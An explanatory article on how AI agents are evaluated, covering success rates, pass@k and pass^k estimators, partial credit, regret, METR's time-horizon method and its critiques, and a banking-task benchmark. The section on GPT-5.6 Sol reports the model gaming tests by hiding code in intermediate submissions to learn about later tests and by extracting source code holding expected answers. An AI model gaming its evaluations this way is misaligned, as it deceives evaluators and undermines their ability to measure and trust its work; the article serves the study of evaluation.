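# Regret, partial credit and pass/fail success rates in the evaluation of AI agents

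## What pass/fail rates, partial credit and regret measure

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. At each step it takes an action, such as running a command, searching a website or sending a message, and uses the result to choose the next one. Developers, customers and government testers evaluate agents by giving them tasks and scoring the results. A grader can mark an attempt pass or fail, or give partial credit for the parts the agent got right. A grader can also compute regret, the gap between what the agent achieved and what the best available strategy would have achieved.

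Pass/fail rates, partial credit and regret can rank the same agents differently on the same tasks. They also differ in how much they show about an agent's usefulness and the damage it might do. Developers train agents on such scores, so the choice of measure affects how future agents behave.

### From a task to a score

The customer-service test in *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) is fairly typical. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes each task as having a simulated customer with an identity, a history and a goal, such as moving a flight to an earlier departure. The agent exchanges messages with the customer and has tools for changing an airline's or a shop's records. Each attempt scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it does not.

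The resulting score depends on both the language model and the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and budget during the test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes a minimal record for every trial that includes the task, the software versions, the budget and the harness configuration, including when a person steps in. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a larger step budget.

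The simplest score is the success rate, also known as the full-pass rate: the share of attempts that meet every requirement of the task. If an agent makes n attempts and c of them pass,

success rate = c / n

and everything short of a full pass counts as zero. With many tasks, testers usually work out the rate for each task and take the average.

### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

Language models produce their output partly by chance, so an agent can pass a task in the morning and fail the same task in the afternoon. Two measures deal with this. Let p be the probability that a single attempt passes, and suppose that attempts are independent. Then pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed:

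pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.7 and k = 5, the same agent has a pass@k of about 0.998 and a pass^k of about 0.168. Which figure is relevant depends on whether the user needs at least one of the five attempts to succeed or all of them.

Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work like customer service, where every caller expects a correct answer. They left pass@k to tasks such as programming, where good automatic tests can filter out failed attempts and keep one that works. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, criticizes pass@k more harshly, pointing out that a twenty-sided die that wins on only one face has a pass@100 of 99.4%, though it wins only 5% of the time. Almost any agent looks good at some k. Brooker accepts the measure where tasks are simple, the checker is reliable and no person has to sift the attempts. Those seem the right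 conditions, and they are easy to verify before publishing a pass@k figure.

The comparison should also include the cost of the extra attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines cost per success as the total cost of all attempts, including failures, recovery work and human review, divided by the number of successes.

In practice nobody knows p, and testers have to estimate both quantities from n recorded attempts with c successes. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The standard estimates are

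estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Both formulas consider every possible group of k attempts from the record. The first subtracts from 1 the share of groups that contain no success, and the second is the share of groups in which all k attempts passed. Simply replacing p with the observed rate c/n gives a biased estimate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), in which Chen and colleagues set out the pass@k estimator, shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. It overestimates pass^k, and the error can be large. An agent with a true p of 0.8 has a pass^8 of 0.168, but raising the observed rate from ten trials to the eighth power gives about 0.29 on average.

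An unbiased estimate can still be very rough. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, which gives an estimated pass^8 of 2.2%, and interprets this too literally as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. With ten trials and k = 8, the estimate is zero after seven or fewer successes, 2.2% after eight, 20% after nine, and 100% after ten. These estimates average out to the right value over many repetitions of the test, but any single one is close to useless. Making n much larger than k fixes this but costs money. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, has 507 tasks with 20 trials each, or more than 10,000 runs per agent.

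Both estimators also assume that the trials are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. For example, if an agent cancels a real order on its first attempt, the second attempt is a different task.

Agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they pass each task. Suppose one agent always passes half of the tasks and never passes the other half, while another has an even chance of passing each task. Both have a success rate of 50%, but pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50% for the first agent and 97% and 3% for the second. A buyer could work around the first agent's failures by giving it only the tasks it can do, whereas the second agent's work needs checking every time.

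### Partial credit

Partial credit is a score between 0 and 1 for the share of a task's requirements or steps that the agent met. If requirement j has weight w(j), and m(j) is 1 when the agent met it and 0 otherwise, then

partial credit = sum of w(j) × m(j) / sum of w(j)

With equal weights, an agent that meets four requirements out of five scores 0.8. Its contribution to the success rate is zero.

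The gap between partial credit and success rate grows with the number of requirements. If an agent meets each of a task's ten requirements with probability 0.9, independently of the others, its expected partial credit is 0.9, but its success rate is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 35%. Partial credit may be a fair guide to how much work is left for a person who will finish the job anyway, though someone had to choose the weights, and requirements with equal weight seldom take equal work. The success rate is the figure that matters if the result goes straight to a customer.

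Partial credit also can't go below zero. An agent that completes four of five steps and then deletes the customer's account scores no lower than one that completes four steps and stops, unless the grader listed "deletes nothing" as a requirement. Even then, the deletion lowers the score by at most the weight of that one item. The scale needs negative scores to represent outcomes much worse than doing nothing.

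### Regret and where it came from

To compute regret, a tester needs a value for every outcome, in dollars, hours or points, and a reference policy, which is the strategy that serves as the yardstick:

regret = value the reference policy obtains − value the agent obtained

An oracle is a reference policy computed to be optimal. No agent can do better than a true oracle on average. If an agent does better than a weaker reference, such as a human expert's result, its regret is negative.

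The idea of regret comes from statistics. Around 1950 Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which says that a person who cannot assign probabilities should choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Leonard Savage objected in a 1951 paper, quoted in Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, that this rule was "ultra-pessimistic" and could make any amount of evidence irrelevant. The alternative named after Savage, minimax regret, is to choose the act whose greatest regret is smallest.

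Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, explains the difference with a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new one costs 1 unit whatever the state of the old one. Using the old one brings an injury worth −10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. Under Wald's rule the person buys a new ladder, and no fallible test of the old one, however reassuring, will change that. If the old ladder is defective, using it has a regret of 9 and replacing it has none. If it is sound, replacing it has a regret of 2. Because regret counts what is lost by replacing a sound ladder, evidence that the ladder is sound can affect the decision. Savage disliked the word "regret" and used "loss" instead. He found "regret" "charged with emotion" and thought it apt to suggest that people always learn how much they lost by a mistake.

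The second source is the problem of learning by trial. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, imagined a player who can toss either of two coins of unknown bias and wins a dollar for each head. Someone who knew which coin was better would toss only that one. Robbins subtracted the player's average winnings per toss from that person's and treated the difference as the loss per toss due to ignorance. If the player picks a coin at random and never changes, the loss can reach 50 cents. If the player stays with a coin after heads and switches after tails, the long-run maximum falls to 17.2 cents. Robbins also described rules that bring the loss per toss to zero in the long run. The player mostly tosses the coin with the better record so far, but goes back to each coin at preset, increasingly rare times in case the record is misleading.

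This became known as the multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, gave the total loss the name regret and wrote it as

R(n) = n × μ(best) − E[S(n)]

where μ(best) is the mean reward of the best arm and E[S(n)] is the player's expected total after n plays. They proved that some regret is unavoidable. For any rule that does reasonably well whatever the arms turn out to be, regret must grow at least as fast as a constant times the logarithm of n, and the constant is larger when the arms are harder to tell apart. For two coins that land heads 50% and 60% of the time, the constant comes to about 4.9. At 10,000 tosses that amounts to roughly 45 lost heads, against 1,000 for a player who stays with the worse coin throughout. So even an excellent learner has positive regret against a reference that knew the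 answer in advance, and anyone reading a regret figure for an AI agent should first find out what the reference knew.

### Ten purchases

Suppose three agents each make ten purchases. The best price is always $100, and a purchase passes if the agent pays at most $120.

| Agent | Prices paid | Success rate | Mean regret | Mean regret, capped at $50 per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $119 eight times, $121 twice | 80% | $19.40 | $19.40 |
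| B | $100 seven times, $125 three times | 70% | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| C | $100 nine times, $1,000 once | 90% | $90.00 | $5.00 |

Agent A's regret comes from overpaying by $19 eight times and by $21 twice, for a total of $194. Agent B overpays by $25 three times, and Agent C overpays by $900 once.

C has the highest success rate and B the lowest, but B has the lowest mean regret and C by far the highest. Agent A never finds the best price, but it passes eight times out of ten because its usual price happens to be just under the limit. With the same purchases, A would have passed every time if the limit had been $121 and never if it had been $118.

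A weakness of mean regret is that it takes a great many trials to estimate when rare, large mistakes account for most of it. All $90 of agent C's regret, for example, comes from one purchase. If C makes a mistake of that size one time in ten, about 35% of ten-purchase tests will contain no such mistake, and in those tests C will have zero regret and look perfect.

One common response is to cap the regret on any single task. With a cap of $50, C's bad purchase counts as $50 instead of $900, its mean regret falls to $5, and it moves from last place to first. Such a cap is appropriate only if paying $1,000 for a $100 item is no worse than paying $150. That may well be true, since the buyer's bank might block large payments or the shop might take the item back. But if the buyer really is $900 poorer, the cap has removed the most important fact in the data. The ranking also depends on the size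 of the cap. C ranks first under any cap below $75, B ranks first under any cap above $75, and C is last again once the cap passes $194.

Graded scores between 0 and 1 contain a cap of this kind even if nobody intended one. If a purchase scores 1 at $100 and loses credit evenly until it reaches 0 at $150, agents A, B and C average 0.61, 0.85 and 0.90. Each average equals 1 minus the agent's average capped regret divided by 50. A pass mark is cruder still, because $121 and $1,000 both count as failures.

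### Why raw regret ranks agents as the mean value does

It would be easy to conclude from the table that regret detects something that ordinary averages miss. It doesn't. On a fixed set of tasks,

mean regret = mean value of the reference policy − mean value the agent obtained

and the first term is the same for every agent. The three agents paid $119.40, $107.50 and $190.00 on average. Subtract $100 from each and the result is the regret column. Lai and Robbins make the same observation about bandits, where maximising the expected total and minimising regret are one problem. What separated the two rankings in the example was the use of dollars in place of a pass mark. The subtraction contributed nothing.

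Recht (2026), in *Should Have Known Better*, a post from a graduate course on feedback and learning, reports that every attempt to explain regret draws the question "Wait, why do we care about that?" One reason is that regret has a meaningful zero. An average price of $107.50 is hard to judge without knowing that $100 was possible. But changing the zero alone cannot change the agents' ranking.

Normalising regret can change which agent ranks higher. Normalised regret is regret divided by a quantity specific to the task, such as the gain available on it, so that tasks of different sizes can be averaged together. Suppose two agents each buy two items whose best prices are $100 and $1,000. The first agent overpays by $10 on the cheaper item and nothing on the expensive one, while the second overpays by nothing on the cheaper item and $30 on the expensive one. The first agent does better in dollars,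 with a mean regret of $5 against $15, but the second does better as a percentage of the best price, with 1.5% against 5%. Someone who wants to save money should prefer the dollar measure, while someone who treats the items as samples of a general shopping skill, and wants each to count equally, has a reason to prefer percentages. RegretBench, a test of when an agent should stop and ask its user a question, averages normalised regrets to measure a general skill in this way.

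Regret also helps compare agents that have faced different tasks. If one agent paid $110 where the best price was $100, and another paid $205 where the best was $200, the raw prices are no basis for comparison. The regrets, $10 and $5, are at least a starting point, because they adjust for difficulty by measuring each agent against the best possible result on its own task. Their accuracy depends on how well the tester knows what that result was.

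An agent's regret depends heavily on the choice of reference. Recht illustrates this with a game in which one player fixes a sequence of reds and blues and the other guesses them one at a time. A guesser who gets half of them right has a regret of half the rounds against a reference that knows the whole sequence and can name each colour. The same guesser can have no regret if the reference knows the sequence but must name a single colour for every round, since that reference also gets half right when there are equal numbers of reds and blues. As long as all agents face the same reference, changing it shifts every agent's mean by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking. The ranking can change if the reference differs between agents, as it does when a tester scores each move against the best continuation from the agent's current position. An agent that ruins its position early then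 has an easier reference to match for the rest of the task.

Worst-case regret behaves differently from the averages discussed so far, as Savage's ladder showed. Under minimax regret, which selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, adding an option can reverse the choice between two existing ones. Herman Chernoff objected to this property in 1954, and Manski lists it among the arguments against the rule. For example, if option f yields 8 in one state of the world and 2 in another, and g yields 4 and 5, the greatest regret is 3 for f and 4 for g, so the rule selects f. Adding an option h that yields 0 and 9 raises the best result in the second state to 9. The greatest regret is then 7 for f, 4 for g and 8 for h, so the rule selects g. A leaderboard that ranked agents by their largest shortfall from the best entrant could likewise reverse the order of two agents when a new one entered.

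### What a threshold throws away

A threshold is the score at or above which a graded result counts as a pass. Applying one discards the distance from the line, and in some cases it is possible to calculate how much that costs. Suppose that an agent's scores follow a normal distribution with a known spread, and that the tester wants to detect a small shift in the mean. If a share p of attempts pass, and z is the distance of the threshold from the mean in standard deviations, then the pass/fail marks keep this fraction of the information in the scores:

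φ(z)² / [p × (1 − p)]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With the threshold at the median, half of the attempts pass and the fraction is 2/π, about 64%. A tester would need 157 pass/fail results to learn as much as from 100 graded ones. Where only 5% of attempts pass, the fraction drops to about 22%, and the tester would need nearly 450. Thresholds are therefore most wasteful on very hard tests, where almost every agent fails, and on very easy ones.

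Erik (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, reports a study with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised medical trials, about two thirds of which had a yes-or-no outcome. Those trials enrolled more patients on average than trials with a numerical outcome, yet had larger standard errors and fewer significant results. The comparison is imperfect because the trials studied different things and some outcomes, such as death, really are yes or no. But the result is consistent with yes-or-no outcomes carrying less information, and it suggests that researchers know they need larger samples and underestimate how much larger.

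In the comments on the post, a reader named Mathias points out that a pass mark can make a difference in variability look like a difference in average performance. Two agents might have the same mean score, with one's standard deviation twice the other's. If the pass mark is one of the steadier agent's standard deviations above the mean, the steadier agent passes 16% of the time and the more variable one 31%. If the pass mark is the same distance below the mean, the steadier agent passes more often, 84% to 69%. A higher success rate on a hard test may therefore mean only that an agent is less predictable.

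Measurements can stay fine-grained until someone has to make a yes-or-no decision. People usually defend thresholds by saying that a company either deploys an agent or doesn't. Another commenter points out that a track coach also has to decide who makes the team, but still uses a stopwatch that shows times rather than just "fast" or "slow".

A pass/fail threshold is correct for tasks where a nearly right result is worth nothing. For example, a payment to an account number with one wrong digit doesn't help the person waiting for the money. *One Success Isn't Reliability* grades its business workflows this way, so an agent succeeds only if it makes exactly the required changes in the company's systems and no incorrect extra ones. In such cases the success rate is a form of regret. If a full pass has value 1, everything else has value 0, and the reference policy always passes, then mean regret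 equals 1 minus the success rate. The choice between the two measures therefore depends on the value of the results that fall short. Pass/fail loses nothing that matters if they are all worth the same, but a payment that went to a fraudster and one that bounced would need different values.

Many agent tasks lie between these cases, in that a good number of attempts produce nothing and the rest vary in quality. Erik's answer to a question about seizure and migraine trials, where many patients have no attacks, would apply here too. With that many zeros, two separate processes may be at work, and it can make sense to analyse them separately, first the share of zeros and then the amounts among everyone else. For an agent, that would mean reporting how often it produces a usable result and how good the usable results are.

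## METR's time horizon: pass/fail results placed on a scale of human time

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests AI agents mostly on software work. It marks each attempt pass or fail and measures how long each task takes a skilled person. It then orders the tasks by that time, so it can summarize thousands of passes and failures as a single length of time, called the agent's 50% time horizon. This is how long a task takes a skilled person when the agent has a 50% chance of passing it.

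The hours in a time horizon describe how long the tasks take people, though they are often mistaken for the time an agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR computes a horizon

METR starts by timing people on tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years' experience on average. The 170 tasks included picking the shell script out of four file names (about three seconds), fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), and writing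 graphics-card code to speed up a trading program (eight hours). The set METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks.

METR calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts only. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no usable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

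The agent then attempts the same tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools the people had. METR's current procedure gives it six attempts at each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

Some tasks produce a graded score, which METR converts to a pass or a fail using a threshold meant to represent human performance. In HCAST, a varied collection of software tasks, the threshold is the score that the human testers were trying to reach. In RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each, it is the average score of human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours. The long-run growth in horizons doesn't seem to depend much on thresholds. Kwa and colleagues checked this with continuous scoring and still found OpenAI's o3 above the earlier trend. METR has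 since proposed continuous measures for work of this kind.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

probability of a pass = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the agent's record. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the bracket by as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

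METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that no family dominates the fit. To compute error bars, it randomly resamples task families, tasks and runs and refits the curve each time, with 10,000 repetitions in the original study.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths.

| Human time | Passes out of 20 | Success rate | Odds of a pass |
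|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 15 | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 5 | 25% | 1 to 3 |

The odds of success fall to a third each time the tasks get four times longer. A curve with h = 4 hours and β = 0.79 (using natural logarithms) passes through all four points, so the 50% horizon is four hours. The 80% horizon is 42 minutes, the task length at which the odds are 4 to 1. The 50% horizon is nearly six times as long as the 80% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six for real agents.

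Now suppose the agent passes eight of the 16-hour attempts instead of five. No curve of this shape goes through all four points any more, and the best-fitting one is flatter. The 50% horizon rises to 6.1 hours, but the 80% horizon falls from 42 minutes to 38, although the agent did no worse on any task. This happens because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the success rates on short and long tasks separately. Thomas Kwa warned of this effect in a January 2026 note for METR.

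Three extra passes in 80 attempts raised this agent's headline figure by half, because they came on the longest tasks.

### The present figures

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. By early 2026, few of METR's tasks were still too hard for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

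METR's update of 20 November 2026 added harder and longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

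The update also included work that no program can check, which METR scored by expert judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on hard-to-score work, but a reader who knew only the 27-hour figure might expect a model to produce a usable evaluation design, since that may well take an expert less than 27 hours.

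### What counts as a pass: GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would later face. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

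To see how much the treatment of such runs matters, suppose that seven of the agent's fifteen failures on 16-hour tasks in the worked example were runs in which the agent cheated successfully.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon in the example | Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 4 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 5.5 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
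| Count as successes | 16.5 hours | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. On that basis Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer pointed out in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counts as success, Sol's horizon is more than 20 times longer. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

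METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Instead, it relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models. That was reasonable, but it meant the horizon contributed little to the conclusion when an independent measurement would have been most useful.

Scoring a cheating run as a failure seems right for a customer, since a program that passes its tests by reading the answers doesn't do the job. It is less clearly right for someone assessing danger, because an agent that cheated might also have been able to do the work honestly, and a score of zero doesn't show that. METR believes that the number of cheating runs depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, not just on the model. Developers can also raise a model's time horizon without any cheating by the model, by training it on automatically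 graded tasks like METR's.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. On METR's software tasks this holds well on average. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in success rates averaged across models. Individual tasks of the same length still differ a great deal in how hard they are for agents. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. A 50% chance of success at a given length therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about which tasks the agent can do.

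How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software repairs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. A company that reads the horizon as hours of its experienced staff's work will overestimate what the agent can replace.

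Outside software the relation can weaken or disappear. In a note for METR, Kwa puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times below those for software, partly because the models perceive the screen poorly. Kwa also cites SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with the prices that clients paid. OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed at it, even though price should roughly track an engineer's hours. Kwa doesn't know why. Perhaps clients pay for urgency or for a long exchange of messages, neither of which makes the code harder to write. A horizon in dollars fitted to those jobs would mean very little, because an agent's success rate would barely change with price.

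### Item-response theory and the flat stretch

There is a way to measure difficulty without timing anyone. Item-response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty, and estimates both at once from the record of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the Rasch model,

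log-odds of a pass = ability − difficulty

where the log-odds is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). An agent with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on a task of difficulty 2. A task that strong agents fail gets a high difficulty even if people do it quickly.

However, these scales have no natural zero. Adding five to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 3.2 means nothing on its own. METR's formula has the same structure but fixes each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of human time. Ability can then be expressed as a length of human time, which is easy to understand, but METR has to assume that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time.

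Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from both the models' results and its human time, and related difficulty to human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, which they allowed to rise or stay level but not to fall. The curve is close to straight over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's set is hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one.

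An improvement from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. To check that the flat stretch was not an artifact of the fitting, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the missing results. Their curves predicted better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the gain came from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the correction mainly affects the earlier part of the trend.

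Difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line with task length beyond 30 hours, where the data end. If METR's next tasks lie on another flat stretch, horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement in the models, and on a steep stretch they could stall even if models kept improving as fast as before.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities from item-response theory, rescaled to fit METR's chart. These abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show the models' general ability on these tasks well but give somewhat inaccurate hours, in which case the ranking of the models would still hold.

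### Errors in the human times

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, questioned the human task times METR uses. METR's calculation treats each time as exact, although some come from very few attempts or an expert's guess. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty in the calculation, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. If the recorded times are systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons move up or down by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

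Counting failed human attempts also raises the horizons, by 28% to 47%, because someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the task takes them more than five hours. In the original HCAST and RE-Bench data, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Kwa argues that the failures can be left out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. That is fair for some failures, but it seems unlikely to be true of all of them when they make up nearly half the attempts. METR's horizons are therefore probably somewhat low.

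Errors in the recorded times affect doubling times less, because a constant proportional error cancels out. If every recorded time is half of what it should be, so is every model's horizon, and the ratio between any two horizons stays the same. Only an error that changes with task length or model strength can distort the trend. ErnestScribbler names one that the public data cannot rule out. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short. If an ordinary expert's time grew by a factor of 2.2 whenever the recorded time doubled, the true doubling time would be about 3.2 months instead of 3.6.

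The human timings are least reliable for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Small decisions in the analysis also affect results more at the long end of the scale. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

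All these re-analyses also use METR's own tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that METR's two public data releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent replications. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days on a different set of tasks, the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks with 2024 models. They suspect that the time estimates for the easier SWE-bench tasks are too low. "Robust to within 10%" therefore describes the arithmetic on one collection of tasks, and another collection could give a quite different rate.

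Extrapolations are even less reliable. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) used an item-response model to fit four plausible trends. All four matched the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

A 50% chance of success is too low for much of the work people want to hand over. Kwa's note says that some tasks where errors have serious consequences and are hard to spot need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but, as in the worked example, it comes from the same two-number curve as the 50% horizon and is not a separate measurement. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, since a shared curve would tend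 to make the two trends alike anyway.

Figures from inside the AI companies suggest that reliability in daily work is far lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For the best model available on 1 September, it estimates METR's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which is a conversion from another index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam also considers the objection that some real requests may be impossible for anyone. These problems could account for a good part of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all of a factor of more than 100. METR's own follow-up work also suggests lower reliability, since agents did substantially worse when METR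 judged their work as a whole and not only by automatic tests.

A 99% horizon can't be measured with present task sets. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. This agrees with a standard calculation: an agent whose true success rate is exactly 99% has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 independent tasks in a row, so it takes roughly 300 straight passes to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Seven bands between 15 seconds and 16 hours would need 2,100 tasks, but METR's January set has only 228. Running the same few tasks hundreds of times would not help, because the agent may fail on kinds of task that the set doesn't contain.

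Measuring a 99% horizon would also require tasks that are almost free of faults. If 2% of the tasks are broken or unfair, even a perfect agent passes only 98%. Its curve doesn't reach 99% at any task length, so METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. The same faults would have little effect on the 50% horizon.

Finally, the tasks would have to be very short. The formula gives the agent in the worked example a 99% horizon of 44 seconds. But the shortest task that agent attempted takes a person 15 minutes, so the figure is extrapolated from the assumed shape of the curve. Measuring it properly would require hundreds of different tasks that take people under a minute. METR considers such tasks harder to design, and reliable human times for them are also harder to get.

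## Office and research tasks graded by checklist: partial credit beside the full-pass rate

Most office tasks have several parts that an agent can get right or wrong separately. To settle a loan, for example, it has to work out the amount, get approval, move the money, update the file and tell the customer. Benchmark designers turn such a task into a checklist, and a program or a language model marks each item. Partial credit and the success rate both come from these marks, so if they rank two agents differently, the difference is due entirely to how the marks are combined.

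### Bank-World

In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) ran four models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks. In the 25 single-turn tasks, the agent gets one assignment and no further messages from its user. In the 25 multi-turn tasks, it works with a simulated relationship manager who supplies information, grants or refuses approval, and changes the instructions. Each model attempted every task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts.

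Bank-World's partial-credit score is called the reward. For single-turn tasks it is

reward = G × (weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria)

where G is 1 if the agent meets every mandatory requirement and 0 if it misses any. The main decision and the required actions are mandatory in every single-turn task. An agent that decides correctly but doesn't carry out the required actions therefore gets zero, though a weighted average without the gate could have given it as much as 0.86. This happened in 173 of the 800 single-turn attempts. In multi-turn tasks, half of the reward comes from programmed checks and half from criteria that a model judges, and missing a mandatory item in either half again sets the whole reward to zero.

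| Setting | Model | Mean reward | Full-pass rate | Attempts at zero / in between / full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 55.0% | 71 / 19 / 110 |
| Single-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 38.5% | 95 / 28 / 77 |
| Single-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 42.0% | 112 / 4 / 84 |
| Single-turn | Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 34.0% | 121 / 11 / 68 |
| Multi-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 | 44.0% | 91 / 21 / 88 |
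| Multi-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 | 36.5% | 96 / 31 / 73 |
| Multi-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 | 42.5% | 112 / 3 / 85 |
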